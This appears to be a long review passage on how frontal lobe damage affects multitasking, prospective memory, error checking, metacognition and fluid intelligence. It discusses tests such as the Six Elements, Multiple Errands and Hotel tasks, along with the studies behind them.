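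In a 2000 study, Burgess, Shallice and two co-workers gave 60 patients with brain damage the Greenwich test, another multi-task test, and questioned them at each stage. They treated remembering the rules, making a plan and following it as separate abilities, which damage in different places could affect separately. Volle, Gonen-Yaacovi and colleagues (2011), in *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory*, summarise the result for patients with damage at the very front of the brain. These patients could learn the rules, form a plan, remember what they had done and say what they should have done, but they "did not do what they intended to do".

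This is better evidence than the 1991 study provided that memory and planning were not the problem, because the researchers measured both in the same people and on the same task. A smaller Brazilian study, in the abstracts of the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, had a similar result. Patients with left frontal lobe damage did badly on an adapted Six Elements Test because they broke its rules, although their strategy was sound. However, they also did badly on two of the study's three standard executive tests, so ordinary testing would not have missed them.

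### Intentions with and without a cue

If the patients' trouble lies in reactivating an intention without a reminder, they should do much better with one. Volle and colleagues tested this in 45 people with damage to various parts of the brain and 107 healthy people.

In the basic task, two words appeared side by side, and the person pressed a key on the side of the shorter one. In another version, the person chose the lighter of two pictured objects. After the person had some practice, the experimenters added an instruction. In one condition, the person had to press the space bar whenever an animal appeared, which happened on 15 of 257 trials. In the other, they had to press it every 30 seconds, and they could see a stopwatch only by pressing a button.

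Patients with damage at the tip of the right frontal lobe responded to the animals about as well as the other patients, but they were late when their only cue was the passage of time. They pressed the space bar about every 48 seconds in both versions, compared with 32 seconds for the other patients and 30 to 33 seconds for healthy people. They did not differ reliably from the other patients on separate tests of attention, holding back a response and following several instructions.

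This is close to what Shallice and Burgess's explanation predicts, since an animal on the screen is a reminder and the passing of 30 seconds is not. Volle and colleagues also take seriously another possible explanation, which is that the same patients were poor at judging time. When they counted silently at a slow, steady pace for what should have been 100 seconds, they finished after 65. But people who count too fast should think that 30 seconds have passed before they have, and press the bar early. These patients pressed it late, so a fast internal clock doesn't explain their main error.

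They may not have looked at the stopwatch often enough. They checked it about 7 times on average, compared with 15 for other patients and 16 for healthy people. Among both patients and healthy people, those who checked less often pressed later. However, the number of checks was available for only three of the patients with this damage, and the difference between them and the other patients could be due to chance. Checking the stopwatch is itself a delayed intention, because nothing on the screen prompts it.

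Chau and colleagues describe a patient, Z.P., who had damage in a similar area, average or better general intelligence, and a poor score for prospective memory. In one experiment he had to respond to a target that appeared now and then while he did something else. He missed it more often than healthy people did, although it was in plain view and he could repeat the instruction accurately afterwards. This is goal neglect by Duncan's definition. In another experiment Z.P. learned two sets of actions and, after a delay, had to reproduce one of them. He remembered both sets but not which one to reproduce. A visible cue is evidently not always enough to prompt an intended action, and some patients may lose part of the intention itself.

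Other frontal lobe patients have trouble with open-ended work that involves no switching between tasks. Chau and colleagues retell the case of an architect who had average or better scores on a wide range of tests after his injury, but could no longer produce designs and had to retire. In a simulated interior design task, he used his professional knowledge to set out the problem and then got no further. He had only one task and presumably didn't forget about it, so an explanation based on delayed intentions explains little about his case. Poor performance on tasks with no clear structure therefore probably reflects more than one deficit.

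### Errands in malls, hospitals and department stores

The original errands test depends on one London street, so researchers elsewhere have had to write new versions for their own shopping centres and hospitals, which makes scores difficult to compare. *Performance in complex life situations* describes a widely used simplified version, in which the person must make six purchases, obtain four pieces of information and meet the examiner at a set time and place. Two observers watching the same person take this version agree closely, with reliability coefficients between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement.

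Antoniak and colleagues wrote a version of the Multiple Errands Test with 12 tasks and nine rules that should work in most large department stores. They replaced posting a letter with returning an item to customer service, partly because many stores have no postal counter. They also added an interruption partway through, when the person learns that they should pick up a store flyer and hand it over at the end. If the person asks for help, the examiner replies only "I'll leave that up to you" or "Do your best".

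Fourteen healthy adults, most of them young and well educated, took the test. Nobody left out a task, and on average they completed 10.8 of the 12 accurately. They still made an average of almost three errors each, though five people made none. Nine broke a rule by speaking to the examiner, though some of them already knew the examiners. Six spent more than the $8 limit. Seven failed to buy a greeting card from the cheap rack, in some cases because they hadn't seen it.

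A clinician therefore learns little from seeing a patient overspend or ask a forbidden question, because healthy people do the same. A clinician learns more when a patient leaves out a task entirely. Some people in the healthy group also failed to carry out delayed intentions. Three did not hand over the flyer and two met the examiner at the wrong time, and some of them said they had forgotten.

The test allows people to create their own reminders, and the healthy participants did so. All 14 looked at the task and rule sheets as they went round the store, and ten ticked off tasks as they completed them. A patient who doesn't think to look at the list in their hand loses this help, and someone who only counts the patient's errors would not notice why they happened.

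Daniel Tranel's group in Iowa gave both 1991 tests to a larger and more carefully selected set of patients (*Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, 2007). The group was mainly interested in nine people with damage to the underside and lower inner surface of both frontal lobes, the areas that EVR's surgery had damaged. Everyone first did the Six Elements Test alone in a room while the examiner watched through a one-way window, then went to a shopping mall for the errands. The table gives the average results.

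| Group | Tasks attempted on Six Elements (of 6) | Errors in the mall |
|---|---|---|
| 9 patients with damage like EVR's | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 8 patients with other prefrontal damage | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| 17 patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 20 healthy people | 4.9 | 3.4 |

On the Six Elements Test, the differences could have been due to chance. In the mall, the patients with damage like EVR's made more than twice as many errors as healthy people, and significantly more than patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex. They also attempted and completed fewer errands than healthy people.

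Two standard executive tests, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the Trail Making Test, in which people join up numbers and letters in alternating order, did not separate the groups of patients. This supports the view that errands reveal problems that office tests miss. But scores on the two tests did correlate with some of the measures from the errands and Six Elements tests, and could account for roughly 20 to 35% of the variation in them. IQ did not correlate significantly with any errands or Six Elements measure.

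Tranel and colleagues doubted that the tests added enough information to justify including them in a standard clinical assessment. The errands test takes patients and staff a lot of time, and the groups did not differ greatly, so a score could not reliably show whether a particular patient had this kind of damage. They thought the tests might work better with other patients. Their own patients had mostly had strokes or operations for benign tumours, whereas Burgess's group had worked largely with people with head injuries and malignant tumours, which tend to affect more of the brain.

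The study also bears on a dispute over why patients do better in the clinic. The neurologist Marsel Mesulam suggested in 1986 that the office might provide enough structure to keep their behaviour organised. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2009) argue that the choice of tests matters more than the office, and that a good test of the missing abilities could take place at a desk. The results from Shallice and Burgess's three patients support this argument, since they failed at a desk as well as in the street. The results from Tranel's patients fit Mesulam's suggestion better, since they clearly failed only in the mall. But a mall differs from a desk in many ways, including noise, strangers and distance, and nine patients may have been too few to reveal a moderate deficit on the Six Elements Test.

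### Whether the scores predict daily life

Psychologists often say that tests like these have ecological validity, which can mean that a test resembles daily life or that it predicts how someone manages in daily life. A test can do one without the other. Suchy and colleagues list 12 studies in which scores on the Modified Six Elements Test were related to some measure of everyday functioning and seven in which they were not, with one study on both lists. Half of the studies they reviewed had fewer than 48 participants.

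Their own study compared the test with four standard executive tests in 93 people aged 60 to 85 who lived independently. The participants reported how well they managed everyday activities, and then did some in the laboratory, such as making change and finding items on a shelf. They also did small chores at home six days a week for three weeks, such as canceling a doctor's appointment or paying a bill. Each chore had to be done within a particular time window, and the way of reporting back often varied. The home chores required people to remember delayed intentions during their ordinary lives, which should have favored a test designed around that ability.

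Suchy and colleagues found that the Modified Six Elements Test predicted performance on the home chores but not on the other two measures, while the standard tests predicted all three. The standard tests explained an additional 12% of the variation in the chores beyond what the Modified Six Elements Test explained, but adding the Modified Six Elements Test to the standard tests did not improve the prediction. When the researchers left out two people with signs of mild cognitive impairment, the correlation between the Modified Six Elements Test and the chores fell just short of statistical significance.

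Part of the problem is reliability. If people take the Modified Six Elements Test twice, their two scores correlate only .43 to .48. A noisy score cannot correlate strongly with anything else, and there is a simple formula for the limit:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

Even if researchers could measure everyday functioning perfectly, a test with a reliability of .45 could not be expected to correlate with it above about .67. For the combined score on the standard tests, which has a reliability of .90, the limit is .95.

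Low reliability is hard to avoid in a test like this. The situation is unfamiliar only once, and someone who ran out of time on the first attempt knows what to watch for on the second. The score also has just seven possible values, and most healthy people are near the top. Suchy and colleagues point out that their participants were healthy and highly educated, so the test might be more useful with people who have obvious impairments. Their results are a good reason not to use the test to look for subtle problems in healthy older people. The results tell us less about patients like the two in the 1991 study who had difficulties despite doing well on the standard frontal lobe tests.

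### The Hotel test

The Hotel test, which Tom Manly and colleagues published in 2002, keeps the structure of Six Elements but uses more realistic tasks. The person imagines working in a hotel. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in euthymic Bipolar Disorder patients* describes a desk with materials for five jobs: making up guests' bills, sorting coins from a charity collection, looking up telephone numbers, sorting conference labels and proofreading. The person has 15 minutes, which is too short to finish the jobs, and must try some of each so that afterwards they could estimate how long each would take. To see the time, they must lift a cover off the clock on the desk. They must also remember to open and close the hotel's garage doors at set times.

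Researchers count how many of the five jobs the person tried. They also measure how evenly the person divided the time. Five jobs in 15 minutes allow 180 seconds each, and the score adds up the differences from that figure, ignoring whether they are above or below it:

total deviation = |time on job 1 − 180| + … + |time on job 5 − 180|

A person might spend 540 seconds on the bills, 240 on the coins and 120 on the telephone numbers, and never reach the other two jobs. These times differ from an even share of 180 seconds per job by 360, 60, 60, 180 and 180 seconds, so the total deviation is 840 seconds. An even division would give 0, and spending all 15 minutes on one job would give 1,440.

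A second person might spend 600 seconds on the bills and 75 seconds on each of the other jobs. The differences are then 420 and four times 105, which also add up to 840. This person tried all five jobs as instructed, though not very evenly, while the first person left two undone, so both measures are needed to tell them apart.

The deviation score also depends on the version. Smith and colleagues used three jobs in nine minutes, which keeps the ideal at 180 seconds per job but lowers the highest possible deviation to 720 seconds. The study *The effects of a Self-Alert Training (SAT) program in adults with ADHD* allowed ten minutes for five jobs, or 120 seconds each. A deviation of 400 seconds would be much worse in either version than in the original.

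*Brazilian adaptation of the Hotel Task* reports a small trial of a Portuguese-language version, in which people with traumatic brain injuries tried an average of 3.1 of the five jobs. They spent an average of 210 seconds sorting coins and 52 seconds proofreading. These times varied very widely, so some people must have spent a long time on a job that others hardly touched. This stage of the work had no healthy comparison group because its purpose was to check that the materials worked.

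There is little evidence that the Hotel and Six Elements tests measure the same ability. Cullen, Brennan and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect*, gave both tests to patients with brain injuries, and the scores of the 17 who completed both had a correlation of only .39. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.11 to .74.

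Both tests correlated more strongly with a new computer test that Cullen and colleagues had designed, in which people have five minutes to play each of four simple games twice. Scores on the computer test barely correlated with scores on a test of visual reasoning, although 17 patients are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Larger studies are needed to find out whether patients still do worse on the Hotel test than healthy people of equal fluid intelligence.

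Cullen and colleagues call all of these "tests of goal neglect" and cite Duncan's definition, but this stretches the term. Duncan's group asked people for the rule after they had broken it and showed that many could follow it when prompted. Scoring a multi-task test involves neither check. A person who tries three of the five hotel jobs may have neglected the other two, misjudged the time, or decided to give the coins more attention.

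### Tones and training

Manly and his co-workers used the Hotel test to find out whether ten people with brain injuries would do better with a reminder that contained no information. In one condition, the patients heard occasional tones while they worked. They had been told beforehand that a tone was a prompt to think about what they were doing and what they were meant to achieve. The tones didn't indicate that they should switch or which job to do next, and didn't come at moments when switching was particularly useful.

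Without the tones, the patients did worse than healthy people of similar age and IQ. They improved with the tones, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Smith and colleagues later adapted the idea for the interruptions in their version of the test.

The improvement strongly supports the view that such patients have a workable plan that fails to come to mind. If they had forgotten the instructions or were unable to divide up their time, a meaningless sound could not have supplied what was missing. Similarly, some people in the letter-monitoring task began to follow a rule after the experimenter asked about it, but those questions were about the rule they were ignoring, while the tones did not point to any particular requirement. The result does not establish that tones bring patients up to a normal level, because a study of ten patients could easily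 have missed a remaining difference.

Brain imaging by Cullen and colleagues shows a related effect of prompting in healthy people. Twelve volunteers played the four computer games in a scanner. In some runs they chose when to change games, and in others a researcher told them when. They played almost perfectly either way, but an area at the front of the right frontal lobe was more active just before changes they chose themselves. Changing games was the same in both conditions, so the extra activity probably relates to deciding when to change.

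Goal Management Training tries to teach patients to interrupt themselves, so that they don't need someone else to sound a tone. They practise stopping what they are doing, stating the main goal, dividing it into steps, learning the steps, and checking what they have done against the goal. Brian Levine and colleagues, who based the method on Duncan's theory of goal neglect, published a randomised trial in 2000. People with head injuries received either a brief course of the training or practice in motor skills. Only those who had the training improved on paper-and-pencil tasks that imitated everyday ones. This shows a short-term benefit on tasks similar to the training, but it doesn't show that people manage better at home.

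In a 2016 Norwegian trial, Sveinung Tornås and colleagues randomly assigned 70 people with long-standing brain injuries to either Goal Management Training with added reminders or a course of education about the brain. Six months later, the people who had received the training reported fewer problems with executive function in daily life. These were self-reports, and participants knew which course they had taken. Frontal lobe patients can also be poor judges of their own difficulties, so a change in what they report may partly reflect a change in what they notice.

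*Rehabilitation of Executive Functions in a Real-Life Setting* describes how a man with schizophrenia, G.O., did a task before and after training. He had to prepare a room for a meeting by setting out name cards and drinks according to a list of rules. Before the training, he began without a plan and put some drinks in the wrong places. When a phone call announced that one guest was not coming, he removed that guest's name card and microphone but left the drink. He fetched the coffee three minutes early and did not check his work. After the training, he read the instructions and thought to look at his watch before he started, and he went back to the rules more often while he worked. This is a single case without a comparison, and he had also done the task before. He had mostly learned to recheck what he had been asked to do, which all 14 healthy shoppers in Antoniak's store did without training.

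## Checking one's own actions: noticing, correcting and judging errors

Checking sounds like a single skill, but it can fail in several ways. Suppose a woman goes shopping for milk, stamps and bread, and comes home without the bread. There are at least four possible explanations:

- She stopped thinking about the bread once she was in the shop, though she would have mentioned it if anyone had asked what she had come for.
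- She looked over her basket at the till and didn't notice that the bread was missing.
- She noticed, but went home anyway.
- She felt sure that she had everything, so she never looked. She feels equally sure on days when she is right, so the feeling tells her nothing.

Checking means comparing what one has done with what was required and acting on the difference. A shopper does this when she notices that the bread is missing and goes back for it. She has to keep the bread in mind before she can check for it, and her sense of how well the trip went may determine whether she checks at all. Lesion studies suggest that brain damage can impair some of these abilities and spare others, although most of the groups studied had fewer than ten patients.

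### Luria's patient

Luria believed that the frontal lobes verify actions as well as plan them. He thought frontal lobe patients fail to compare the result of an action with their original intention. Luria, Pribram and Homskaya tested a 43-year-old office worker at her bedside in Moscow (*An Experimental Analysis of the Behavioral Disturbance*, 1964). She had a large tumour pressing on her frontal lobes, mainly the left.

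An examiner told a patient to tap twice whenever the examiner tapped once. She repeated the instruction correctly and then tapped once. When asked what she had done, she said she had tapped once, and when asked whether that was correct, she said yes. She knew the rule and what she had done but didn't compare them. In another task, she had to raise a fist when the examiner raised a finger. She usually raised a finger and called it correct because it matched the examiner's, when she should have compared it with the instruction.

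At other times she knew something had gone wrong and still couldn't fix it. She had to lay out black and white draughts pieces in a repeating pattern of one black and two white. She got the pattern wrong, said she had become confused, and got it wrong again on the next attempt. She finally succeeded when the examiners wrote the sequence with the word "black" in black and "white" in white, so she could copy the colours.

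Luria and his co-authors considered whether she had not taken in the instructions properly or had failed to relate the outcomes of her actions to the instructions. They favoured the second explanation, because she could pick out a named symbol from a row of up to twelve and could repeat instructions even while she was breaking them. But they also found that instructions she remembered did not control her movements. That could explain her errors, and poor checking could explain why she so often called them correct.

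They also asked her to judge another person who made deliberate mistakes. She did slightly better than when judging herself, but she rejected one correct response. Her worsening illness cut the experiment short. A second frontal lobe patient was worse at judging his own errors than other people's. Luria and colleagues urge caution about the first case because the tumour was so large. She died about a day after surgery, and swelling had spread through the left half of her brain.

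In a three-page paper, *Error recognition and utilization produced by injury to the frontal cortex* (Konow and Pribram, 1970), Pribram returned to the difference between recognising an error and using it. Later experiments measured the two separately in small groups of patients.

### Noticing an error and using it

Many of these experiments use the flanker task. A row of arrows appears for a fraction of a second, and the person presses a key to show which way the middle one points. The arrows around it often point the other way. People make mistakes under time pressure even though they understand the task, and they often notice their mistakes at once.

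Modirrousta and Fellows (2008), in *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, gave this task to 19 healthy people and five patients with damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The damage centred on the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area that becomes more active when people make errors. In one version, participants had to correct any error by pressing the other key. The patients corrected 66% of their errors and the healthy people 68%, but the patients' corrections took an average of 709 milliseconds, compared with 223 for the healthy people. The patients were slower in general, but their corrections were still delayed after the researchers allowed for each person's usual speed.

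In another version, participants reported their errors by pressing a separate key. The four patients who could do this version reported 43% of their errors, compared with 64% for healthy people. The difference could be due to chance, but a study of four patients could easily miss a real deficit. The result for correction is more convincing because all five patients were slow to correct their errors. Modirrousta and Fellows conclude that this area helps people to anticipate an error while they are still making it. Someone who has forgotten the bread has several minutes to notice, so a delay of half a second would hardly matter.

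A study of seven men with damage slightly further forward comes closer to separating noticing an error from making use of it. Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, had them say "correct" or "wrong" after each of 512 trials. Six of the men had scored in the normal range on every test in a set that included reasoning and memory. The patients identified their errors as well as people without this damage did, but they did not respond more accurately just after a mistake, as people often do.

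This is the pattern that interested Pribram, except that doing better on the next trial is different from correcting an error. The first is like taking a list to the shop next week, and the second is like going back for the bread. A patient could lose one ability and keep the other. For example, slowing down after an error is a common way of adjusting, and Modirrousta and Fellows's patients did this about as much as healthy people, even though they were slow to correct their errors.

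Maier and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Healthy people normally show a brief signal called the error-related negativity within about a tenth of a second of a mistake. In the patients, this activity hardly differed between errors and correct responses, so people evidently don't need the early signal to notice an error. *Error awareness and the insula*, a review, offers a possible reason by linking conscious noticing of errors mainly to the insula, an area of cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes.

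Damage to the outer surface of the frontal lobes had more varied effects in the seven patients studied in Ullsperger and von Cramon's *The Role of Intact Frontostriatal Circuits in Error Processing*. The researchers told them to correct every error they noticed. The early signal was weaker in the group as a whole, but four patients corrected their errors normally. The other three were severely impaired, and their damage reached deeper, into fibres that connect the frontal lobes with areas involved in controlling movement. Participants could respond to an error only by correcting it, so these three may have failed to notice their errors, or noticed them and failed to act.

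### Monitoring after right frontal damage

Donald Stuss, Michael Alexander, Tim Shallice and others tried to link such problems to particular parts of the frontal lobes. They ran reaction-time experiments with around 40 frontal lobe patients, whom they grouped by whether the damage was to the left outer, right outer, upper inner or lower inner surface. Shallice and Cipolotti review the results in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*.

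Patients with damage to the upper inner surface of the frontal lobes were slow at even the simplest tasks. In one, they took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond, compared with 607 for healthy people and between 533 and 643 for the other groups of patients. Stuss and colleagues attributed this to a loss of what they called energisation. In the Norman and Shallice model, a chosen action loses strength within seconds unless the supervisory system keeps boosting it, and these patients would have trouble supplying the boost. Energisation is therefore close to keeping a requirement active. In a separate study, 55 frontal lobe patients counted a long, slow series of tones, a task that requires little except sustained attention. Patients with damage to the inner surface had an error rate of 13%, compared with 1.6% for healthy people, while patients with damage to the right outer surface performed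 normally.

The patients with right outer damage had a different problem. In an experiment with 38 frontal lobe patients, participants pressed a key when a stimulus appeared, between three and seven seconds after a warning. The longer they had waited, the more likely the stimulus was to come at the next moment. For example, if it were equally likely to come after three, four, five, six or seven seconds, the chance at three seconds would be 1 in 5. If it had not come by five seconds, the chance at six seconds would be 1 in 2, and if it did not come then, it would be certain to come at seven.

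Healthy people took advantage of this and responded 30 to 40 milliseconds faster after long waits than after short ones. So did three of the four patient groups. The group with right outer damage was slower after long waits, but responded normally when the wait was the same on every trial. Stuss and colleagues argued that these patients didn't register that nothing had happened yet, and so didn't prepare more as time went on.

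Buying the bread is also an event that hasn't happened yet, so this kind of monitoring may matter for errands. But the patients had to keep track of events on a screen, not compare their own actions with a requirement. The relevant group was probably also very small. *Multiple effects of prefrontal lesions on task-switching* (Shallice, Stuss and colleagues, 2008) reports on 41 patients from the same series, only six of whom had right outer damage. The clear deficits in switching between two tasks appeared there in the other three groups. This suggests that poor monitoring does not simply reflect difficulty with demanding tasks, although six patients are too few to rule out a switching problem.

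Antonino Vallesi and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment with 58 people who had brain tumours, testing them before and after surgery. Before surgery, patients with right prefrontal tumours responded 55 milliseconds faster after long waits than after short ones, but after surgery this gain was only 10 milliseconds. A change within the same people is better evidence than a difference between groups. However, patients with left prefrontal tumours also gained less than normal, 15 to 25 milliseconds, both before and after surgery. Shallice and Cipolotti conclude that there is "some support" for the idea that monitoring depends most on the right side, and the evidence doesn't justify a stronger claim.

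### Breaking rules in word and drawing tests

Shallice and Cipolotti were also among the researchers who later linked poor monitoring to the left side, based on how often patients break a test's rules. In *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* (2020), Cipolotti, Molenberghs and colleagues tested 53 patients with damage to one frontal lobe and 24 healthy people. Participants took a spoken version of Milner's word-production test, with one minute to say words beginning with each of the letters F, A and S. They were not allowed to repeat words or use names, such as "Samantha".

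Patients with left frontal damage broke the rule about names and similar restrictions an average of 2.28 times, compared with 1.04 for patients with right frontal damage and 0.70 for healthy people. The left frontal average was about 0.7 standard deviations above the right frontal average and 0.9 above the healthy average. The patients with left damage also produced far fewer words, so the difference between them and the other groups was even greater per word.

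Cipolotti and her co-authors doubt that these patients had a general difficulty in keeping to a goal, because that should also have lowered their scores on tests of fluid intelligence. The frontal lobe patients did not score significantly below healthy people on those tests, and the correlation between their scores and their rule breaks was only .18. Rule breaks were more common after damage to the left dorsal anterior cingulate and to part of the fibre bundle that joins the two halves of the brain. Other studies have linked the anterior cingulate to detecting conflict and errors, so Cipolotti and colleagues suggest that the patients monitored their answers poorly.

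The repetitions are a problem for this explanation. Avoiding repetition requires keeping track of what one has already said, which seems to need at least as much monitoring as avoiding names. Yet patients with left frontal damage repeated themselves about as often as everyone else. Counting rule breaks also doesn't show whether people noticed them. Someone who says "Samantha" and immediately adds that names aren't allowed has a different problem from someone who carries on.

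The patients also did a drawing test in which they had to join dots with exactly four lines. Those with right frontal damage broke the most rules, an average of 1.88 compared with 0.30 for healthy people. However, they did not differ reliably from those with left damage, who averaged 1.06. So the side of the brain that matters may depend on the material, and rule breaking may not be a single deficit.

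### Judging how well one did

People can also be good at a task and poor at telling when they have got it right. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*. They showed people two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and asked which had more. After each answer, the person rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about two thirds of the 200 trials right. A second task, also with 200 trials, tested memory for words and used the same kind of confidence rating.

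The researchers scored the ratings with a ratio from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise:

metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ ÷ d′

The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") shows how well a person can tell the two options apart, and is 0 for someone who is guessing. Meta-d′ shows, on the same scale, how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the d′ that someone with ideal insight would need to give equally informative ratings. Efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. If a person has a d′ of 1, but their ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal judge with a d′ of 0.5, their efficiency is 0.5. Dividing by d′ means that someone doesn't get a poor score for insight just for being bad at the task.

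| Group | Correct on dots | Average confidence on dots | Efficiency on dots | Efficiency on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex | 65.9% | 3.91 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| 11 patients with temporal lobe damage | 65.6% | 3.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 19 healthy people | 64.6% | 4.15 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The patients with prefrontal damage judged the dots as well as the other participants. They weren't overconfident on average, but their confidence was much less related to whether they were right. Their efficiency was about 1.4 standard deviations lower than that of healthy people, and the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for IQ, which averaged 96 in these patients and 112 in the healthy group. The difference from temporal lobe patients, whose average IQ was closer at 102, is less certain because it was statistically significant on one test and just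 missed significance on another.

Fleming and colleagues conclude that judging one's own performance is not a single ability, because the same patients judged their memory for words normally. They acknowledge that confidence about dots may be harder to get right, and that they had no patients with the reverse pattern. Other evidence suggests that prefrontal damage can affect confidence in memory too. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) reports that monkeys' judgements of their own memories depended on an upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex. Modirrousta and Fellows had participants watch a series of letters and respond when one matched the letter two places earlier. When healthy people responded wrongly, they said they were only "somewhat certain" 70% of the time, compared with 14% for the patients.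 But only three patients and four healthy people made enough of these errors to be included.

A shopper can check their shopping against a list, but a person who misjudges dots has nothing to compare their answer with. Patients like Fleming's might therefore easily notice a missing loaf if they looked. Poor insight is more likely to do harm by making people feel that they don't need to look. Better evidence may come from a planned study of how insight changes over a year in 246 stroke survivors, described in *Metacognition impairment in stroke* (Tang, Hui and Leung, 2025).

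### Is goal neglect a failure to check?

Someone who ignores the sign in the letter-monitoring task, or never starts two of the jobs in the Hotel test, has not checked their work successfully, but poor checking did not necessarily cause the error. Shallice and Cipolotti describe monitoring and checking as processes that come late in thought, after the person has already missed the moment to act. Duncan's account and that of Shallice and Burgess place the failure earlier, when a requirement should have started to guide behaviour. The letter-monitoring results fit this, because few people kept slipping once they had begun to follow the sign, as they should have if they relied on constant correction.

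But an early failure in the letter task didn't have to last. Each block had 12 trials, so a person who noticed the error after the first could have got the other 11 right. When the experimenter pointed out the error, even the older adults who had failed throughout two blocks began to follow the sign, so they could evidently use information about an error once they had it. Maier's patients had nearly the opposite problem, since they noticed their errors but didn't benefit.

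A check has even more time to work in the errands test, where the person can go back for a forgotten item at any point before the end:

chance of leaving an errand undone = chance of missing the moment to do it × chance that no later check catches it

Suppose, as an invented example, that a healthy shopper forgets to do 20% of her errands at the right time but later notices and does 90% of these, leaving 2% undone. If brain damage doubles her lapses to 40% but spares her checking, she still leaves only 4% undone. If she loses only her checking, she leaves 20% undone. Good checking can therefore hide a serious problem with remembering what to do, and losing it can greatly increase the number of errands left undone.

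Forgetting an intention and failing to check one's actions are hard to treat as separate problems, because people also have to remember to check, usually without a reminder. A patient who can't recall an intention without a prompt may forget to buy bread and then, for the same reason, forget to check for it. The patients who did badly on the Greenwich test seem to have had this problem, since they could say afterwards what they had done and what they should have done. They could probably have compared the two during the test if someone had asked, whereas Luria's patient often couldn't do so even when the examiner asked.

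An examiner could tell these problems apart by stopping a person two minutes before the end of the Hotel test and asking whether anything was left to do. A patient who immediately turned to the untouched proofreading would only have needed the reminder. One who looked at the instructions and said everything was finished would have trouble noticing errors. One who pointed to the proofreading but went back to sorting coins would have recognised the error without correcting it.

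## Whether the patients' intelligence is intact

A patient who spends the whole Hotel test sorting coins may have lost a particular kind of control over his behaviour. He may also be less intelligent than he was before the injury, in a way his IQ score doesn't measure. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

John Duncan thinks frontal damage lowers fluid intelligence. In his view, fluid intelligence tests largely measure how well someone can build and use an internal model of a task, and these patients build poor ones. The average score on the Wechsler scale (WAIS) can hide such a loss.

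Paul Burgess, Tim Shallice and Donald Stuss believe that the frontal lobes support several distinct control functions. If so, a patient could lose one of them, such as the ability to reactivate an intention, and still reason as well as before. Stuss and Alexander criticise older research on memory for treating the frontal lobes as one unit, and report that damage to different frontal regions affected memory in different ways.

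Smith and colleagues, including Duncan, have a third explanation for failures on open-ended tests such as Hotel. These tests draw on so many abilities that damage almost anywhere in the cortex can lower a patient's score, so two patients with the same low score may have little else in common.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the patients have lost only fluid intelligence, they should do as well as healthy people whose fluid intelligence is equally low. If they have lost a separate control function, they should do worse than those people, and a patient who does badly on one open-ended test should tend to do badly on others. If Smith and colleagues are right, patients should also do worse than those people, but a low score on one open-ended test should only weakly predict a low score on another.

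### Three patients with WAIS IQs above 125

Baddeley and colleagues report scores for three patients they and Burgess tested. All three had major frontal damage that clearly affected their behaviour, and researchers had taken patients like them as proof that frontal damage has nothing to do with intelligence.

| Patient | Age | Side of damage | WAIS IQ | Culture Fair IQ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
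| A | 53 | left | 126 | 87 | 39 |
| B | 29 | both | 130 | 109 | 21 |
| C | 52 | left | 128 | 99 | 29 |

The average gap is 30 points. In their 1995 journal article, Duncan and colleagues put the loss of fluid intelligence at 20 to 60 points.

Some of this gap would exist without any brain damage. The researchers picked these patients partly for their high WAIS scores, and people with an exceptional score on one test usually have a less exceptional one on another. If the two tests have a correlation of .7 in healthy people, which is a plausible figure but an assumed one, then:

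expected Culture Fair IQ = 100 + 0.7 × (WAIS IQ − 100)

A healthy person with a WAIS IQ of 128 would score about 120 on the Culture Fair on average, so selection accounts for roughly 8 of the 30 points. Healthy people's scores would vary around their expected score with a standard deviation of about 11. Patient B scored 12 points below expectation, which is unremarkable, but Patient A scored 31 points below, which would be very rare in a healthy person.

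The norms may account for a few more points, because an IQ compares a person with a reference group, and tests with different reference groups can give the same healthy person different IQs. Age matters too, since Baddeley and colleagues' healthy volunteers in their sixties scored 16 points lower on the Culture Fair than on vocabulary. The two patients in their fifties had larger gaps than the 29-year-old, as one would expect if age contributed. But it probably didn't contribute much, because Roca and colleagues' healthy participants, who were 48 on average, scored only about 5 points lower on the Culture Fair than on a reading-based estimate of IQ.

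Selection and norms together might therefore explain 10 to 15 of the 30 points. The 1995 study also included five patients with damage outside the frontal lobes, and *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) notes that these five did not show the discrepancy. This is some evidence against attributing the discrepancy to the norms, although Cipolotti and her colleagues also point out that the groups were small.

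Patients who were not selected for a high IQ, such as the seven who did the letter-monitoring task, give a better estimate of the typical loss. Their Culture Fair scores averaged 11 points below those of matched healthy people, with individual results ranging from 22 points below to 3 points above. Both groups took the same test, so its norms can't have caused the difference.

Larger studies give similar averages. Roca and colleagues' 44 frontal lobe patients scored 91 on the Culture Fair and their healthy volunteers scored 104, although both groups' reading suggested an IQ of 110. Cipolotti and colleagues gave 146 frontal lobe patients and 165 healthy people 12 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which a person chooses the missing piece of a pattern. The patients solved 7.1 on average and the healthy people 8.7, a difference of two thirds of a standard deviation, or about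 10 IQ points.

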